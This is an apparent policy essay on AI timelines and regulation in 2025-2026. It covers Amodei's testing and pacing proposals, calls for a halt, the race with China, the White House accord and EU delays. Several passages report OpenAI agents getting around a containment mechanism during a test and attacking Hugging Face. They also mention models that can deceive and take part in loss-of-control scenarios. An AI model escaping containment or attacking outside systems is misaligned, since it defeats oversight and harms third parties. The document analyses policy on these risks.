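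He changed his position because the evidence of danger had changed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that frontier models posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". In terms of the decision rule, he had become more confident about D and e. His expected date mattered less, since in 2024 he already believed that powerful AI was a few years away but did not ask for binding rules.

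Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold, meaning a set number of calculations used in training. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable, much as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei thought AI might soon need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials than those for aeroplanes, but he did not want lawmakers to go that far yet.

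By mid-July, Altman and Hassabis had published plans too. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that all three men wanted independent testing before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

In September, Amodei went further and called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work and oversight can keep up. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do.

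He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something useful to study. He thought an extra "year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Advocates of early action often ignore the objection that extra time helps only if someone can use it, and his argument answers that objection.

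Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf objected that the banking supervisors Amodei took as a model are effective only because the government requires them. This objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement than to the whole plan, since Amodei also asked governments to require his rivals to admit evaluators.

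### The warning about the internet

The most disputed part of the September essay was Amodei's worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of computers under an attacker's control. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported this as a danger that could come "as soon as six months from now", which is accurate but gives only the earliest date. Amodei did not predict a takeover by March 2027. Even if none has happened by September 2027, he could still have been right that a swarm was capable of one.

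*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes security experts who said a complete takeover of the internet was close to impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. A swarm of AI agents also needs expensive computing to keep running, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its operator little once it has infected other people's machines. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this "a clear leash". Companies can cut off agents that rely on their commercial models, and attackers who use freely available models have to pay for the computing themselves.

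The Hugging Face attack may also be a poor guide to ordinary conditions. Sabin noted that it happened during a hacking test, and that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security around the test was extremely lax. If so, better security could prevent many such incidents. But Misra's point bears more on the remedy than on the size of the harm, since an agent can cause damage even when it is pursuing a goal people gave it.

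An attack could be disastrous without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to affect the whole world. Ortutay recalled that in 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The weaker claim that agents could soon do damage on that scale has much more expert support than Amodei's version, and it is enough to support the argument that AI could do grave harm.

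### Rivals agree, and critics ask for more

The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared. About an hour after publication, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through. Berkowitz noted that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.

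Their agreement is some evidence that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond Anthropic, but it does little to support the 6-to-12-month window. Altman and Hassabis did not mention the window in the posts that Berkowitz quoted, and Musk's three words could refer to the whole essay or only its main idea. None of the posts specified how long a delay should be. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Huang dissented and Washington called the plan a hoax.

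In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, but by November, Parekh explained, he also wanted regulators to be able to block training inside the company. The change follows from his account of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

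Amodei's proposed speed limit would stop a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and said that delaying its next training run had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

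In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticised Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, in which case six waits would delay that point by 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the "year or two" that Amodei had said would help so much. Both totals are probably too high, since staff could go on improving AI with older models during each wait. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary wait seems far too short for the purpose Amodei gave.

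Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described growing complaints from the AI safety community, which Anthropic "once counted as its closest ally". Terry (2026), writing from the political right in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### The demand for a halt

Häggström wants AI companies to stop. He compares them to drivers in thick fog near a cliff and says that slowing down will not save them. Scher and colleagues also want a halt, through an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

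Like Amodei, they believe that AI may soon become very powerful and could do terrible harm. They reach a stronger conclusion because they also believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. A regulator would not know either, so a law that required tests could do little good. In the decision rule, they think e is close to zero for anything short of a halt.

A halt would cost far more than a testing law. If it cost 100 times as much, it would have to prevent 100 times as much harm for the threshold to stay the same. Scher and colleagues believe it would, because nobody can recover from extinction. They call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

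Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers build more dangerous models within the same limit.

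Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are too large to give up, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The main disagreement is therefore about how hard the safety problem is. Pacing could be enough if one or two extra years of research would make a large difference, but it would only postpone the disaster if the problem takes decades to solve.

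Supporters of a halt disagree about who should stop first. Häggström thinks a company that is on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a single American company stopped, its rivals would catch up even sooner, because other American companies are closer behind. Stopping alone would therefore have to achieve most of its effect by persuading others, and Häggström does want companies to raise awareness as well as stop.

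The argument for a halt depends less on the date than the arguments for most rules do. If superintelligence were 25 years away, Scher and colleagues would still want to prevent it until somebody had solved the safety problem. They have a separate reason to hurry, because a halt gets harder to enforce over time. Chips spread to more owners, and better algorithms make a training run of any given size more dangerous each year, so a limit on training runs that was low enough in 2025 could be too high by the time governments agreed to it.

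## Arguments that a near or uncertain date is no reason for strict rules now

Many opponents of strict rules accept that powerful AI may arrive soon. Some treat a near date as a reason not to regulate, because they fear that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Others want lawmakers to wait for better evidence, or to deal first with the harm AI already causes.

### The race with China

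The argument from competition runs as follows:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
3. China is close enough to get there first if the United States slows down.
4. Strict rules would slow American companies by enough to lose the lead.
5. The two countries cannot agree to slow down together.
6. Strict American rules are therefore dangerous.

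Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* argues that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could endanger trillions of dollars of investment.

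The White House turned the argument into policy in July 2025. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Under the plan, agencies would revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and would consider a state's AI laws before giving it federal money for AI. The plan still left room for "prudent" state laws, and it included government testing of models and research into how models work.

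Trump took a harder line with the states that December, after the Senate had voted down a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He wrote on Truth Social that the United States was beating every country but that this "won't last long" if 50 states made their own rules, as quoted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. Three days later, on 11 December, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants conditional on a state not enforcing such laws.

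The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. He can withhold some federal money from states or sue them, but judges decide the lawsuits. States still kept legislating, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 their lawmakers were returning with more targeted bills.

One strict federal law would resolve Trump's complaint about 50 sets of rules, so that complaint isn't an argument against strict rules either. But in March the White House (2026) asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, forbid states from regulating AI development at all, and create no new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress agreed, security agencies would have to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but no agency would have the specific job of writing rules for the models.

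The December order does not depend on AGI arriving soon. Trump never mentioned AGI in it, and he described the present as "the earliest days of this technological revolution".

### What the first country would gain

Being first with a powerful technology does not always bring a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and this monopoly did not prevent the Cold War.

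Suppose that China is seven months behind and both countries progress at the same speed. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, American models can do tasks about four times as long as Chinese ones can. That could matter a great deal in a war, but China would have equally capable models seven months later. The advantage lasts only if the leader can use it to block the follower, or if AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap keeps growing.

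People who expect that second possibility have the strongest reason to want their country to be first, but also to fear losing control of the AI. A system that improves itself so quickly leaves little time to find out whether it is safe, and a country gains nothing by being the first to build something it cannot control. The Action Plan concedes part of this, saying that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence.

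Economic advantage also depends on adoption. According to the same plan, slow adoption, especially in large organisations, limits the benefits of AI more than a shortage of models does. Officials blamed complicated regulation, but also distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Good rules could therefore help the United States benefit from AI, even if they slightly delayed the next model.

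### How much of the lead a rule would use up

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimated six months. Both estimates could be wrong about the laboratories' strongest systems, because outsiders can only compare released models.

A seven-month lead can absorb some rules and not others. The table assumes that the rules bind only American companies and that Chinese companies keep their present pace:

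| Rule | Effect on American research | What happens to a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Almost none | It stays |
| Test each model for a month before release | Little, if the next model is already in training | Customers wait a month, but the delay does not grow |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to build its successor | Each wait adds to the last | It disappears during the third or fourth wait |

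The argument from competition is therefore a serious objection to a US-only speed limit like the one Amodei proposed, but a weak one to requirements for disclosure and testing. The last row is an upper limit, since research with older models would continue. But a month of testing could stretch to six if the government had too few testers.

Some rules would protect America's lead over China. If a Chinese group stole the best American model, it would close most of the gap in a day, provided it had the chips to run the model. A law requiring companies to guard their models better would make such a theft less likely.

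The government can disrupt companies' work even without a strict law. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers might decide American AI was too risky to rely on. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's later framework for testing models "voluntary" in name only. A company might lose less time to a written rule with a deadline than to officials who can intervene at any time.

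The US lead over China in AI also depends on things other than safety rules. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor the United States could control. If Chhabra (2025) is right, a government worried about China would gain more from tighter export controls than from looser safety rules. Anthropic repeated the point in a May 2026 policy paper, warning that AI safety could become much harder to monitor if Chinese companies caught up, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*.

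The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that many people in the debate want to believe both that everyone must slow down and that America must move as fast as it can, which are incompatible. Anthropic would answer that a longer lead gives America time to be careful. That answer is consistent, but it depends on chip export controls working. If China can make enough of its own chips, America has to choose between keeping its lead and slowing down, or get China to slow down too.

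### Whether both countries could slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development if it started to escape human control, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted. The prospects for agreement depend partly on how dangerous each government thinks it would be to win. In this example the scores are invented, and a higher score is better for the United States:

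| What happens | Score if AI looks easy to control | Score if AI looks hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are careful | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

If AI looks easy to control, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China reasons the same way, both race and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. An agreement not to race would need penalties severe enough that neither country would gain by cheating.

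If AI looks hard to control, a country that races alone scores only 2, so the United States would prefer to be careful as long as it could see that China was careful too. The two governments would still need inspections, but mainly to reassure each other.

Inspections are difficult. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would run an executive council that would have to agree unanimously to any special inspection, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). On that wording, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. But a refusal would be a warning to the other country, which could respond by leaving the agreement. Data centres for frontier training are also large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to find than a hidden laboratory.

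American policy on working with China on AI safety changed within weeks. At the start of October Trump rejected calls for such cooperation, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An agreement can't yet be ruled out, but it is far too early to rely on one because Trump gave no details.

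### From a "conspiracy" to a voluntary accord

Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied on social media. He wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and said only China was happy about it. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

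In the table's terms, Trump thinks AI is easy to control, but Altman evidently does not. In a post that weekend, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This conflicts with Sacks's earlier accusation that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would gain from it, since the same rule can't both bankrupt the company and enrich it.

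On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

- internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems
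- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and oversees the repairs

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote only that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

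The companies' commitments originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors, however, have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and it would choose and pay the auditor itself.

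Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the companies were already following several of the recommendations and that similar controls had failed before. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its model off the internet during testing, but the model got around it before the Hugging Face attack. Promising to have controls is therefore much less useful than checking whether they work, which is the part of the accord with no completion date.

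The accord makes the argument from competition harder to use against modest laws. If outside audits and board oversight are compatible with beating China, a law requiring the same audits would add little for the six companies beyond some paperwork and the risk of a fine. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. A better argument for that preference than competition is that companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks when the technology changes. But they can abandon it just as quickly, and a company that is falling behind has the most reason to do so.

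### Waiting for better evidence

Someone with no opinion about China might still want to wait:

1. Good rules depend on evidence about which harms are likely and what prevents them.
2. There is little evidence about AI that nobody has built yet.
3. Rules based on guesses may achieve nothing and be hard to remove.
4. Better evidence will arrive in time for lawmakers to use it.
5. Lawmakers should therefore wait.

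The first three premises are reasonable. Amodei himself gave them as his reasons for not asking for detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and other researchers argued in 2024 that lawmakers should also consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a chatbot's instructions for making a poison are also in any library, restricting the chatbot prevents very little harm.

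Bommasani and 19 colleagues made the best-known case for basing AI policy on evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that evidence should shape policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster, but they do not conclude that lawmakers should wait. Governments could monitor harm after models are released, protect outside researchers who look for faults, and encourage companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices.

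Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based", and warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are easier to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no records. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are a good example of the disclosure problem. When lawmakers see little evidence of danger, the technology may be safe, or companies may be withholding the evidence.

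The history of tobacco shows why the party with the evidence should not decide when there is enough of it, but it does not show that AI companies are hiding a comparable harm. By the 1960s many studies had examined smokers with lung cancer, whereas nobody has studied an AGI. Several AI companies were also asking for regulation in 2026, which tobacco companies seldom did.

In practice, Casper and colleagues want much the same policies as Bommasani and colleagues. They list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, such as registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The dispute is over what governments should do about a severe danger while evidence is still limited.

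The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts and backed by 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or useless. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and if AI improves suddenly, it may be too late to reduce the risk. The report gives two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, or they can require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

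How long a government should wait before imposing a strict rule depends on how much anyone will learn in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless rule does 1 unit of harm and a necessary rule would prevent 20. If there is a 2% chance of that larger harm happening in the coming year, waiting a year adds 0.4 units of harm on average. If a good research programme has a 60% chance of showing in that year that the rule is needless, waiting avoids 0.6 units on average, and the government should wait. If nobody is collecting evidence and the chance is only 10%, waiting avoids 0.1 units, and the government should act. A government therefore can't justify waiting for evidence while refusing to make anyone produce it.

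Premise 4 also depends on lawmakers acting once the evidence arrives. Events in 2026 were a fair test of this, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that a model could be dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. The administration reacted with two directives in June, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as a more cautious stance after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted. That response was in doubt in May, when Trump put off signing a planned order on advanced AI after Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg phoned him with objections, according to Fortune (2026).

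Congress did much less. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Senator Mark Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). According to the same article, Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. In both cases, the damage had already begun. A near miss like the Hugging Face attack may not move Congress, even when the evidence convinces experts, because voters have no loss to complain about.

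### Why the EU postponed some of its rules

The European Union also chose to wait, but for a different reason. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states settled on these dates:

| Rules | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
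| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and official guidance were late, and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities who would enforce the rules. It did not argue that these uses had turned out to be harmless. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software would have to guess how to prove that its product complied, which would be expensive. The Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to reduce what EU digital rules cost businesses.

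The standards were late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023 and expected them in 2025. Critics could still reply that the reasons were convenient, because European companies and the American government had both been pressing for weaker rules.

The postponement has little bearing on AGI, because the duties of companies that make general-purpose models kept their original dates. If anything, it is a reason to start early. Writing the law took three years and writing the standards is taking longer, so a legislature that waits for conclusive evidence will have to wait again while engineers work out the details.

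### Whether talk of AGI hides present harms

Another objection is about attention:

1. Lawmakers and the public can attend to only a few problems at once.
2. Warnings about AGI draw their attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions.
3. The present harms are certain, and the future ones are speculative.
4. Lawmakers should therefore put the present harms first and stop planning around AGI.

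An editorial in *Nature* gave the short version in its title in 2023: *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested premise 2 in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it causes now, or described its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

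The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them much more. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to who chooses to read about catastrophe.

But the experiments measured worry, and a senator who is equally worried about fraud and extinction may still have time for a hearing on only one of them. Participants also read a few headlines once, which is very different from hearing about AGI every week for three years. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings about AGI make the public care less about bias or fraud, but weak evidence about what legislators do.

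Legislators' record suggests that they can work on both AGI and present concerns. In the autumn of 2025, California adopted SB 53 for frontier models and, within weeks, a separate law on companion chatbots. The state bills that Fortune described in June 2026 often dealt with ordinary situations in which people meet AI without knowing it. In Washington, present concerns have crowded out AGI rather than the reverse. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress begin with a long list of measures to protect children, then cover scams, electricity bills and copyright. Only one item concerns frontier models, and it is about making sure that security agencies understand them.

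Premise 3 is also weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, causing a present harm of the kind that people who warn about AGI had predicted. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents would help the victims of today's attacks as well as people worried about later ones.

In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on the technology itself.

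They therefore want institutional reform and more societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whatever its source. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer against criminals, foreign armies and swarms of AI agents, and would be safer even if AGI never arrived.

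In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence could make society less safe if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though very important, technology. They reasoned that if a government lets only a few companies build powerful AI, those companies become single points of failure, and everyone depends on their being careful.

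The argument from slow adoption is more convincing for jobs than for attacks. An insurer may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, which gives lawmakers time to respond to unemployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so whether or not the company had adopted them. Resilience also takes years to build, because thousands of hospitals, water companies and town halls have to replace old software. If AI could carry out such attacks cheaply by 2028, much of that work would be unfinished, and restrictions on the most dangerous models would be needed until it was done.

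## Whether predictions have changed lawmakers' decisions

Lawmakers have heard for years that AGI is near, and some now repeat the predicted dates. It is much harder to show that a prediction changed any lawmaker's decision. A senator might vote to require tests of AI models a week after a chief executive says AGI is two years away. The prediction may have persuaded the senator, but so may a recent hacking incident, an opinion poll, an approaching election or a donor.

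Three questions help to separate these causes:

1. Did an official give the prediction as a reason for the decision?
2. Did the decision come after the prediction, and does it make sense if the prediction is true?
3. Do incidents, public opinion, elections and lobbying money explain the decision less well?

The evidence that a prediction influenced a decision is strong if all three answers are yes. It is moderate if another cause explains the decision about as well, and weak if another cause explains it better or no official mentioned the prediction.

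Officials' public statements don't reliably show whether a prediction influenced them. An official may quote a date to justify a decision they had already made, and a lobbyist's prediction may persuade an official who never mentions it in public. Knowing about a forecast is also weak evidence that it changed an official's decisions. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, in which a race with China can end in human extinction. He continued to oppose rules that might slow American companies.

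### Von der Leyen and human reasoning by 2026

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a speech about the EU's next long-term budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this in 2026.

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen argued for a more flexible budget and did not discuss regulating AI. She said that the EU had committed 90% of its money in advance and that its arrangements for moving money around covered less than 4%. She gave AI as one example of a change that nobody had planned for, and also mentioned the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, storms, floods and heatwaves.

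Von der Leyen gave no source for the date, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission supplied sources and quotations. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to reply and named four people: Amodei, Huang, Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The Commission also cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature.

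On 10 November, 73 scientists sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed it (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). Its opening calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). It names the three executives but not Bengio, who does not run a company that sells AI models or chips. Leaving him out made the Commission's sources look more one-sided than they were.

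The sources still gave weak support for "next year". Of the executives' best-known predictions, only Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 comes close to that date.

The speech may also not have been based on these sources. According to L'Indipendente, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply included a link whose address was associated with ChatGPT. If staff used a chatbot to look for support after the request arrived, the four names are a defence the Commission put together months later, and the speechwriter may have got the claim from somewhere else.

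The Commission replied to the scientists that it was not predicting human-level AI in the next year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should stay flexible, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech.

In July 2025 von der Leyen proposed a seven-year budget of €2 trillion and called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" (Liboreiro, 2025). The proposal fits her argument, but the pandemic and the war had already given the EU reason to want a more flexible budget, because both had forced it to find money that its budget had not provided. There is fairly good evidence that her speech drew on company leaders' predictions, but only weak evidence that those predictions changed the budget.

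The European Commission's AI Continent plan, from April 2025, is a better example of a decision that predictions of AGI may have influenced. It proposed "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the next frontier models, which Shrishak and Birhane quote it as saying should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission therefore gave the expectation of AGI as a reason for the centres, and they make sense if that expectation is right. But European governments also wanted to depend less on American technology, which explains the centres about as well, so the evidence that predictions changed the decision is moderate.

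Both decisions were about spending. On regulation, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the AI Act's rules because technical standards were late. If the Commission truly expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, it had a strong reason to work around the late standards instead.

The scientists wrote that repeating such claims undermined the Commission staff's ability to judge what AI companies told them, just when the Commission had to regulate those companies. This is plausible, but neither side has produced an example of a regulator who treated a company leniently because of the speech.

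### Why the Senate rejected the moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei criticized it that June in the New York Times, partly because he believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

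The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amodei got the result he wanted, but the senators who led the effort to remove the moratorium gave different reasons from his.

Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who offered the amendment, said the moratorium could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy online. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, talked about consumer protection, citing robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation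 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* (Senate Commerce Committee). Neither senator mentioned AGI in her statement.

Blackburn's negotiations are further evidence that she cared about protecting musicians and children. She had agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, that would have shortened it from ten years to five and spared some state laws, including ones that protect musicians' voices. She gave up the compromise late on 30 June because it did too little for children, News From The States reported. A senator who expected AI to transform the world within two years would have found a five-year moratorium nearly as bad as a ten-year one, and an exemption for musicians irrelevant.

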